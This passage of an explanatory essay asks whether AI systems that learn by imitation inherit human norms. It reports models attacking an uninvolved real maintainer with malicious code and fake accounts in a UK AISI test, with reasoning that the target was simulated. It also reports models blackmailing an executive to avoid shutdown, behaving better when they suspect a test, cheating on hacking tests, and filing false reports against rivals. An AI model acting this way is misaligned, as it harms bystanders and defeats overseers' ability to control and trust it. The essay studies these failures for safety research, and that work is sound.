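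The reader largely conceded, but still thought that what children first imitate might shape their later drives. Byrnes's reply is convincing for honesty and kindness, but less so for norms such as how close to stand to a stranger, which most people follow without ever considering an alternative. Byrnes could say that they have an unconscious wish to fit in. But if an unconscious wish can explain any act of imitation, it is hard to find a case that would count against his view. The zoo visitors who copied a stranger's useless steps are hard to explain on this view, since they had no obvious reason to admire the stranger.

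### The case that imitators are safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, so the better a system is at imitating people, the less likely it is to do both.

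Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that a learner might settle on "make tea as well as possible" because it is a simpler idea than "make tea as a person would", and then seize the world's resources to make sure it succeeds. They reply that nobody in the training data has ever made tea that way, and that a system capable of taking over the world would also be able to notice this difference from human behaviour.

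Another argument is that a system which predicts people's plans must contain a planner, which might pursue aims of its own. One reply is that predicting people only requires planning the way people do, which is often a bit lazily. Another is that the system only uses the planner's output to make a prediction, and nothing in it carries out the plan.

The most elaborate argument adapts a 2019 paper that van Merwijk co-wrote about learned systems with goals of their own. Part of a network might have such a goal, imitate people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue the goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove this part, because another part of the network has to do the imitating and this one contributes only by not interfering. Training would tend to put its parameters to better use. They admit that their reply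 is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how future networks are built.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not rule out lesser harms. A faithful copy of a con man would not wipe out humanity, but it would cheat people. Their argument also covers only systems that developers train to imitate. They contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, which they consider dangerous because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. Developers have trained current language models with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

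### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that imitation makes a system anything like a person. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk by doing this. If she did, she would confuse the drunks with one another, and her predictions would get worse.

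People often predict someone else's anger by letting themselves feel a little of it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because all human brains have the same basic structure. A language model starts out with nothing in common with the people it has to predict, so it probably predicts them in some other way. They conclude that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would be imitating the kindness in them.

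Drunkenness suits the argument unusually well because being drunk would make the actress worse at predicting drunk people. Being considerate doesn't interfere with prediction, so she could predict considerate people and be considerate herself. For many norms, a performance is also enough. If she played a considerate woman every day, she would always wait her turn, and the other people in the queue would have no complaint. The argument therefore has to rest on the risk that she might drop the role, or might not know how to play it in situations the script doesn't cover.

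Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Cohen and Hutter about whether an imitator will keep behaving like a person. Neither side expects it to resemble a person on the inside. Cohen and Hutter think that training for accuracy keeps its behaviour human anyway, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the internal strangeness to matter in the end. Situations that resemble the training data cannot settle this, because both sides expect humanlike behaviour there.

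*Can't we just train it to act like a human?* applies the same reasoning to upbringing, which bears on van Merwijk's hope that household robots might learn values as children do. A child's response to kindness or a scolding depends on how human brains work. The paper argues that the Soviet Union failed to raise perfectly selfless citizens because people are not blank slates. An AI isn't one either, and the same lessons might teach it something different. But a language model that has learned from billions of human reactions starts with more knowledge of people than a machine that has seen none. It can at least predict how a child would take a scolding, whether or not it responds in the same way.

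### Compliance as pattern completion

Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares all assume that people's conduct depends on something that an AI copying it may lack. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject this assumption. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model does. A person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this account, part of the person's mind predicts what they would do, and the prediction becomes their action.

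Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana and chooses between them without adding up rewards. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembered that eating apples is forbidden, she would avoid them in many other situations too.

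The theory treats sanctions as information in the same way. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister doesn't hear it and suffers no penalty, but the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister. Goals also work this way. A person who has "maximise quarterly profits" in mind will complete the pattern by doing what profit-seeking managers do. With enough repetition, a person follows a rule she once had to recall without thinking about it, because it has become part of how she completes patterns.

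If this is right, an AI system that copies human conduct also picks up compliance with norms, in much the form that people have it, and needs no separate motive to comply. Leibo and colleagues applied this idea to AI safety in an earlier and longer version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). AI safety researchers used to worry that a cleaning robot would throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody had put phones into its reward function. A system built on a language model can already tell the difference, and one can instruct it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues said that when such systems fail, as when a user tricks a chatbot into dropping its rules, they seem to lose track of the role they are playing rather than to be indifferent to the damage they do. That described the systems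 of 2024, which were trained with less reinforcement learning than today's.

The theory explains why people follow so many norms automatically, and why they often can't say what the rule is. It explains less well why some people know a norm and ignore it. A psychopath and his brother grew up with the same examples, so they should complete the same patterns. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the two men have different ideas of what "a person such as I" does. That answer would also cover the teenager who avoids skateboarding because someone he despises does it, since he sees himself as a different kind of person. But then a person's sense of who he is plays the role that desires play in Byrnes's account, and the theory has to explain where that sense comes from. Leibo and colleagues start from adults who already have a culture and deliberately leave open how they acquired it.

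Leibo and colleagues also claim that their theory is simpler than theories based on reward because it needs only one mechanism. But that mechanism is a network with a vast number of learned parameters, and almost any behaviour could be the most likely continuation of some pattern. To compare the theory fairly with Byrnes's account, researchers would need a case where the two predict different things, such as a person who moves to a new country and admires nobody there. Byrnes would expect her to pick up little of the local etiquette beyond what was useful to her, whereas Leibo and colleagues would expect her to absorb a good deal of it through exposure.

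The two accounts mostly agree about language models. In both, a pretrained model complies with norms because it continues human patterns. They differ on what happens when developers want the model to do things that no human has done.

### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, Byrnes explains why he expects future AI to lose its inherited good behaviour. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that an AI couldn't found a successful company or invent a new branch of science by chance, so something must explain how it found the right actions among the countless useless ones. He knows of only two explanations that could work. Either the AI imitates people who know what to do, or it has aims for the future and searches for actions that achieve them.

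Byrnes argues that goal-driven search is ruthless by default, because it uses any means that work. If developers punish such a system for lying, it may learn only that getting caught is bad. He points to earlier reinforcement learning agents, which were notorious for exploiting loopholes. One program playing Tetris paused the game forever so that it could not lose.

He thinks language models will never get far beyond what people have already written if they continue to rely mainly on imitation. In that case, he expects researchers to reach superintelligence with another kind of AI that relies on search. If researchers do reach it with language models, he thinks they will have done so by adding goal-driven search. He expects the superintelligence to be ruthless in either case, unless researchers first find a way to prevent it.

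Byrnes thinks that search can occur without ruthlessness. People pursue goals and invented all of science without help, yet most are not ruthless. He attributes this to their social drives, and he researches how to build something similar into a machine. He claims that nobody knows how to do this yet.

Readers proposed several ways imitation might survive. One argued that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate their ability to invent things. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying a new branch of mathematics, but not how he learned it, at least not well enough to learn a subject that nobody has invented. Another reader suggested that developers could keep training a system's character while it learns, and that the system might interpret new experience through the values it already has, as people do. Byrnes thought that a system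 that keeps learning for long enough needs some measure of success to stop it from drifting into nonsense, and that pursuing this measure would gradually override whatever the system had copied from people.

To make "far beyond human data" precise, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have built up new sciences as humanity did. He believes language models as we know them could not do this.

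### Proofs that nobody had written

Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This conjecture dates from 1859 and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The models could not have copied a human proof, because no human had ever written one.

The proof shows that systems built on imitation can do more than repeat what people have done. It doesn't pass the sealed-box test, because people had posed the problem and supplied more than 150 years of mathematics. Byrnes could also say that the proof fits his prediction, if reinforcement learning and search took the models past human mathematicians. So what the result means for his argument depends mainly on how much each stage of training contributed.

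*Foom & Doom 2* credits imitation with 99% of a language model's competence and illustrates this with made-up figures for a difficult proof. The last column below converts those figures into the number of times each stage doubled the chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% | 3 |
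| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% | 5 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95% of the doublings, which is close to what he claimed. But the share depends heavily on the problem. If pretraining raised the chance only to 10⁻³⁰ for a problem unsolved since 1859, getting from there to 30% would take another 98 doublings, compared with 66 from pretraining. The later stages would then supply most of the doublings. The proof alone does not show which set of numbers is closer to the truth. A model that needs a thousand attempts to find a proof is mainly using what it copied, but a model whose chance is 10⁻³⁰ would not be expected to find one in any feasible number of attempts.

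When a reader asked what would change his mind, Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and still got a system that was not ruthless. He might also be confused if a model that was not ruthless did things its pretrained version had almost no chance of doing, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be nearly that improbable, but it would not show how the model that found it treats people.

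Mathematics is also the field where goal-driven search has the least opportunity to be ruthless, because a strict proof checker accepts only valid proofs and there is nobody to deceive. The goal can even be outside the model. If a program generates thousands of attempts and keeps the one that passes, the whole procedure searches for a proof, although each attempt may only continue human mathematics. Byrnes doesn't object to ruthless systems that play chess or design chips. So the proofs support his view that going beyond people takes some kind of search, but not the claim that search leads to ruthlessness. A system that runs a company would be a better test, because deceiving customers can be profitable.

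Whether reinforcement learning preserves what a model copied depends on what it rewards. Developers sometimes penalise a model for drifting from its pretrained behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and *r* is the extra reward for one action over another, the best policy multiplies the copied odds of that action by *e*^(*r*/β). The copy in the bakery example jumps the queue 2% of the time when the baker is looking and 18% when he is not. Suppose developers then reward it for fetching bread quickly, so that jumping the queue earns 1 point less than waiting when the baker is looking and 1 point more when he is not. With β at 0.5, the odds of jumping fall by a factor of about 7.4 when he is looking and rise by the same factor when he is not. The model now jumps the queue 0.3% of the time when he is looking and 62% when he is not.

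## How often AI systems break norms they know

A model trained to jump the queue when the baker isn't looking could still explain how queues work. When a real system breaks a norm, nobody knows the cause in advance. Suppose a robot sent to collect a parcel rolls past five people waiting at the counter. The table gives four possible explanations, each with a change that should make the robot wait if that explanation is right.

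| Why the robot broke the norm | What should make it wait |
|---|---|
| It did not know that people queue there | Telling it the rule |
| It knew the rule but did not notice that it applied | Pointing out that five people are standing in a line |
| It gave the norm less weight than its task | Making the parcel less urgent or the wait shorter |
| It thought the situation was unreal | Showing it that the people are real |

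Telling the robot the rule is a poor test of whether it already knew the rule, because this would also help a robot that knew the rule but failed to recall it. Pointing out the line without stating the rule is a better test, since it should help only a robot that already knows what a line means.

The causes can also combine. A robot under time pressure may look less carefully or conclude more quickly that the people are not real. Some breaches have nothing to do with knowledge or motives, such as when a robot tries to join the queue but ends up in the middle of it.

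### Errands in homes and streets

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models control a character in 550 simulated scenes. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each model saw the scene through the character's eyes, received an errand and chose from a fixed list of actions, such as picking something up or speaking to someone. The model could complete every errand with or without breaking a norm. In one scene, the errand was to go to a bin across the road, and a pedestrian crossing was in view. The researchers scored only the model's actions, not what it wrote about manners.

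Without any reminder, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of 1,650 trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. In almost half of the trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. The researchers then repeated every scene with a broad cue, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with a specific one, such as a reminder to use the crossing. The table shows percentages of all trials.

| Cue | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal | Failed by overlooking the norm | Failed by trading norm against goal |
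|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
| Broad | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| Specific | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

The last two columns come from an AI classifier that gave each failed trial a single label. As the cues became more specific, overlooking the norm became much rarer and trade-offs became more common. One reason is that a model cannot weigh using the crossing against its errand if it does not consider the crossing at all. Once a cue leads it to do so, it can make the detour or take the direct route anyway. The cue may therefore reveal an existing conflict.

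However, the trade-off label also covers trials in which the model followed the norm but failed the errand, so many trade-offs were not breaches. The share of such trials rose from 4.4% without a cue to 13.2% with the specific cue. In one task, a lost character had to ask for directions without interrupting people who were talking. The specific cue made the models more likely to respect the norm, which they did in 92.7% of trials, but they both respected it and completed the errand in only 42.7%, compared with 56% without a cue.

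The classifier's labels are also rough. A human checker who could see the classifier's answers agreed with 97 of 120. The classifier's instructions allowed it to call a failure a trade-off whenever a model did part of its task and broke the norm, but that behavior doesn't show that the model weighed the task against the norm.

Further tests of Gemini 3 Pro give better evidence about the cause. The model apparently knew most of the tested norms but did not recognize that they applied. It followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes without a cue and 70.4% with the specific cue. Describing the relevant parts of the scene in the prompt, without stating the rule, raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%.

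That conclusion needs some caution, because a few of the descriptions came close to stating the rule. One included an instruction to consider whether to enter a bedroom with an open door. Zhao and colleagues also did not check whether the norms from the database were relevant to the scene.

Some of the norms are debatable too. In one task, a friend asks the character to help find his ball, and going into a bedroom to look for it counts as a breach. Without a cue, the models followed this norm in 0.7% of trials, but many guests would also go in. In another task, a hungry character has to eat some bread and then wash the bowl. No model washed it without a specific reminder, perhaps because each treated the task as finished once the character had eaten. The overall figure of 24.7% therefore probably makes the models look ruder than they were.

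Even when told the rule, the models did badly at crossing the road and queueing. They used the pedestrian crossing in 38.7% of trials, hardly more than the 37.3% when they weren't told. Telling them not to cut in line helped more, but only raised proper queueing from 9.3% of trials to 32%. They may have had trouble planning a route or finding the end of the queue. In NormGym, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded once it had been told the norm, so how hard a norm is to carry out depends greatly on the setting and the model.

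### The Mythos 5 incident

Most breaches in those scenes would draw mild disapproval at most. A far more serious one happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept the code. The rules against such conduct are laws and moral rules as well as social norms, and they must have appeared many times in the large amount of human text the model was trained on.

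In a UK AISI cybersecurity test, AI models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. UK AISI reviewed its 122 runs of the same challenge with several models and found 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainer who was offered code did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

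During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the organisers had invented them. It might have attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. AISI did not know at first how far this was true, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then made up to 16 further edits, saying for example that the maintainer's account was older than the test, that the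 maintainer was outside the test's scope and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 steps. A second AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nobody could be harmed. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer, using the same summaries.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked, or prepared to attack, just as often as before, including in all 25 runs with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

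If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was invented, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it attack less. Ignorance of the norm does not explain the attacks either, since the model could identify what was wrong with them. It seems more likely that the model gave less weight to avoiding harm than to finishing the task.

That explanation doesn't easily fit the response to one of the edits, which stated that going through the maintainer's project would not lead to the protected data. A system that simply put its task ahead of other people should then have stopped. Mythos 5 may not have believed the note, or it may have been following its own plan, because the edited summary still listed further steps against the maintainer. A model that treats its notes as instructions could continue without weighing whether it should, which would help explain why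 Mythos 5 stopped when ordered to but not when given facts. A replay with the plan removed would help settle whether the plan was the reason.

Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm a real person. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

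### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

The models write out their reasoning before they act, so the researchers could look for signs that the models had considered the harm. In the replays, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the models may not have noticed that a norm applied, even though they could recognise the harm when asked.

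When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, it often argued that the person was part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date, 2026, suggested a simulation, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June of that year.

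In one of the arguments, Mythos 5 used the norm against attacking uninvolved strangers as a reason for breaking it. It argued that the organisers of a proper exercise would never have it attack such a stranger, so this person could not be one. This reasoning is circular because Mythos 5 assumed that what it was doing was allowed. Someone could justify eating a colleague's lunch in the same way, by reasoning that the lunch must be his own because he would never take anyone else's.

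Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also took that view more often as an attack went on. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs. In 18 of them, the new information suggested that the maintainer had no connection with the test, and it suggested the opposite in only one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards a convenient conclusion. If they are right, Mythos 5 claimed that the target was unreal partly because it was pursuing the task, so the two explanations cannot be fully separated. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

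A model can also start with good reason to believe that its targets are simulated and that nobody can be harmed. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude still needed to notice when the evidence changed.

### Results for newer models

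Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, to find out whether the incident was isolated. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to look for another way in. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

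| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
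| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that an attack would not work, so its clean record may be due more to a lack of skill or opportunity than to the norm. Opus 4.8 might also have attacked more often if it had not run out of working memory in about three quarters of its runs.

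The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not do so otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

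A model that thinks its situation is unreal can behave worse or better as a result. It may see an attack as harmless if it thinks the other people are simulated, but it has a reason to behave well if it thinks its own conduct is being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which was true. Its attacks are therefore weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

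Järviniemi and colleagues still warn against dismissing such attacks, because models sometimes also conclude that they are in a simulation during real work. They cite OpenAI's finding that a model thought this in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

A model's capability does not seem to predict how often it breaks norms. In a separate analysis of attempts to cheat on hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, and that more capable models cheated about as often as less capable ones. The institute thinks the details of training matter more than capability.

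These percentages don't show how often models break norms in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations where breaking a norm was tempting. In the hacking tests, they had also switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models have.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

An earlier study had found models that named an ethical objection and then ignored it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

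Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat, so they knew the norm and had noticed that it applied. The most natural explanation is that they gave the norm too little weight, although the goal that outweighed it was sometimes the model's own survival rather than its assigned work. Telling the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it, much as the order not to attack did with Mythos 5. The blackmail rates are far higher than one would expect in a real office because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down.

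The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. So believing the situation was fake doesn't explain most of the blackmail. The comparison was not controlled, because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to suspect a test may also have led it to behave better.

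### What a model's stated judgement shows

Mythos 5's answers show that it could at least work out that an attack would harm a real person. The answers became more accurate as the researchers added evidence, so it was not just repeating a stock phrase. Hart's observer has the same kind of knowledge about the traffic lights.

The answer is much weaker evidence of what the model values. A model with no task to finish gives up nothing by saying that an attack is harmful. People also judge more strictly than they act, as the students with psychopathic traits did when they called an act unacceptable but said they would do it. We might say that a person judged sincerely but gave in to temptation. It is less clear what this would mean for a model that produces both the answer and the attack by continuing a text.

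Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. One way to picture this, based on Leibo and colleagues' account of human behaviour, is that the model answers a question about harm as a careful adviser would, but approaches a hacking contest as a determined contestant would. The instructions in AISI's test did tell the model not to give up if its first approach failed. The model could play both roles well without either reflecting its true opinion.

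A model's stated judgement might also be only a prediction of what people would say, like the models' estimates of American opinion. This makes little difference when the question is whether a real person would be harmed, because correctly predicting an informed person's answer gives the correct answer. It matters more when the question is whether the attack is wrong, because a model that only predicts disapproval could use exactly the same words as one that cares about the victim.

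However, their conduct might differ. If a judgement expresses something the model values, changing the judgement should usually change what the model does. In the replays, the added evidence changed Mythos 5's answers but not its attacks, so the judgement it gave when asked had little influence on its conduct in that setting. Opus 5.5 acted in line with its judgement, but it may have done so because it suspected it was being tested.

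Researchers can also look for this judgement in a model's internal computations while it acts. Anthropic's safety assessment of Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal computations indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This suggests that it didn't simply fail to notice the norm, although the finding concerns reckless actions in general, not the attack on the maintainer. The same internal signal could stand for "this is wrong" or for "people would call this wrong". To tell these apart, researchers would have to find cases where the model expects people to be mistaken.

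## Ways of giving an AI system a reason to comply

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed incidents such as the attack by Mythos 5 partly on the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Teaching such a model more about norms would not help much, because it can already recognise when it is breaking them. It needs a reason to comply, and people can provide one by punishing breaches, building in something like the human liking for approval, or training the model on the reasons for good conduct.

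### Penalties and the chance of detection

Suppose an AI agent cares only about its payoff. It gains *g* by breaking a norm, others detect the breach with probability *p*, and detection costs the agent a penalty *F*. It complies when

*g* < *p* × *F*

With a penalty of 10 and a 50% chance of detection, the agent passes up any breach that would gain it less than 5. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, the same penalty deters only breaches worth less than 1. The enforcers would have to raise the penalty to 50 to deter the same breaches as before.

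If a system gets better at hiding what it does, penalties have to rise to stay as effective, but there is a limit to how high they can go. The harshest penalty an online platform can impose on an agent is usually removal, and the agent then loses only what it would have earned afterwards. In a game of 15 rounds, an agent that earns 1 point a round loses 10 points if the platform removes it after round 5, and nothing if it is removed after the last round.

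Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. If the platform penalises compliant agents with probability *q*, an agent cannot avoid the whole risk by complying, and the condition becomes

*g* < (*p* − *q*) × *F*

If the penalty is 10, a platform that punishes half of all violators but also 40% of compliant agents deters only violations that gain the agent less than 1. It would deter the same violations by punishing one violator in ten and no compliant agents.

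Penalties can influence an AI system both during and after training. During reinforcement learning, a penalty makes the punished action less likely in future, whether or not the system anticipates the penalty. After training, a language model can read about a penalty in its instructions and take it into account, as a driver does with a sign about fines.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) studied penalties during learning, using simulated agents that gathered berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished anyone who did. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the agents' returns further because it gave them more practice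 at enforcing rules. The agents' compliance depended on others having already learned to enforce the taboos.

An agent trained like this may go on avoiding the berry after the punishment stops, if nothing retrains it, much as Heyes's Victorian child keeps standing up when adults enter. But if the agent can see whether a punisher is nearby, it may learn to avoid the berry only when one is.

### False reports

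Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied penalties applied after training. They had language models compete in three simulations, as advertisers on social media, as rival chatbots and as fishing businesses sharing a lake. The instructions set out norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising. Any agent could report another to the platform.

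Half of the agents were bad actors. The researchers made some of these by further training a model on bad advice and insecure code, none of which had to do with advertising, chatbots or fishing. These agents competed with compliant ones, which were copies of the same model trained on good advice and secure code.

At first the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The bad actors broke the norms more often, and in the advertising and chatbot simulations they also filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In those two simulations, the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators, so *p* and *q* in the formula were almost equal and an agent had little to gain by complying.

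In the fishing simulation, the same bad actors mostly reported real violators. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report whoever is doing it. An advertiser, by contrast, gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make the reporting system harder to abuse. A small AI model checked each report before the platform acted on it. In one version, the platform also removed anyone whose report failed the check, but this punished an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. In two others, each reporter had a reputation between 0 and 1. The more elaborate of these used the formula

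reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of reports that the check confirmed, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets how heavily rejected reports count. Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.67. If *k* is 3, one false report cuts this to 0.33 and a second to 0.17. An agent that files ten true reports and ten false ones ends up at 0.07. If true and false reports counted equally, it would still have 0.52 and could keep mixing the two. The platform checks an accusation only when the accusers' reputations add up to at least 0.67, so an agent that repeatedly files false reports soon can't trigger a check on its own.

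The table shows how well each system separated violators from compliant agents when the bad actors were the ones trained on bad advice and insecure code. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| What the platform did | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed every agent reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also removed false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
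| Used reputations, with equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Used reputations, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The researchers also tested bad actors simply instructed to be aggressive or to abuse the reports. Removing false reporters worked best against agents explicitly told to abuse the system. Reputations with growing penalties were the most reliable overall, coming first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and bad actor.

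These scores measure which agents the platform removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to vary the chance of removal and compare how often agents break the norms.

The same experiment would show whether penalties lead an agent to internalise the norm or to comply only instrumentally, like Anna at the red light. An agent that complies only to avoid penalties should start breaking the norm once the gain exceeds the expected penalty, whereas one that has internalised the norm should hardly react when detection becomes less likely. Instrumental compliance may be enough for an advertising agent whose posts anyone can read.

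An AI system that could escape human control needs a reason not to. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, wants an AI's motives to keep it from going rogue even in situations where it could succeed, which he calls "dangerous inputs". Testers can't safely create such a situation to see what the AI does, and the AI may recognise a harmless imitation.

### Why rewarding approval may teach an AI to look good

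People often comply even when they face no penalty. Byrnes attributes much of this to Approval Reward, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he considers how to build something similar into a machine. The machine he has in mind is a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", not one of today's language models. He imagines that researchers have built it after working out how the human cortex learns, and that it learns by reinforcement. So far it lies and cheats whenever that serves its goals, and the programmers ask him what reward function to write instead.

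Developers could reward the AGI whenever a person approves of what it does. Byrnes expects this to teach it mainly to come across well. Suppose Hugh asks the AGI 100 questions. He likes the honest answer to 90 of them, but for the other 10 he would prefer a flattering falsehood, and he can't tell that it is false. An honest AGI wins his approval 90 times and one that flatters him on those 10 wins it 100 times, so the reward favours flattery.

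The same problem arises with any norm, because people can reward only the compliance they notice. Every rewarded act is one that somebody noticed and approved of, so an AGI could learn to want people to notice and approve of what it does.

One remedy would be to stop training at a point when the AGI has learned honesty but not yet flattery. Byrnes doubts that such a point exists. How an answer comes across affects Hugh's immediate reaction, and a system that learns by predicting what happens next will easily pick up on this. Byrnes therefore thinks the system will learn to come across as honest before it learns to be honest.

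### Pride that starts from a desire

His alternative is based on two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends may admire connoisseurs, so he becomes one to share in their admiration. Or Bob may love wine, then come to admire other people who love it, and feel proud to be someone they would admire.

Byrnes wants an AGI to become honest the way someone who loves wine becomes a connoisseur. The programmers would make it dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It would come to admire people who are clear and truthful, and Approval Reward would then make it proud to be clear and truthful too. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty the same way.

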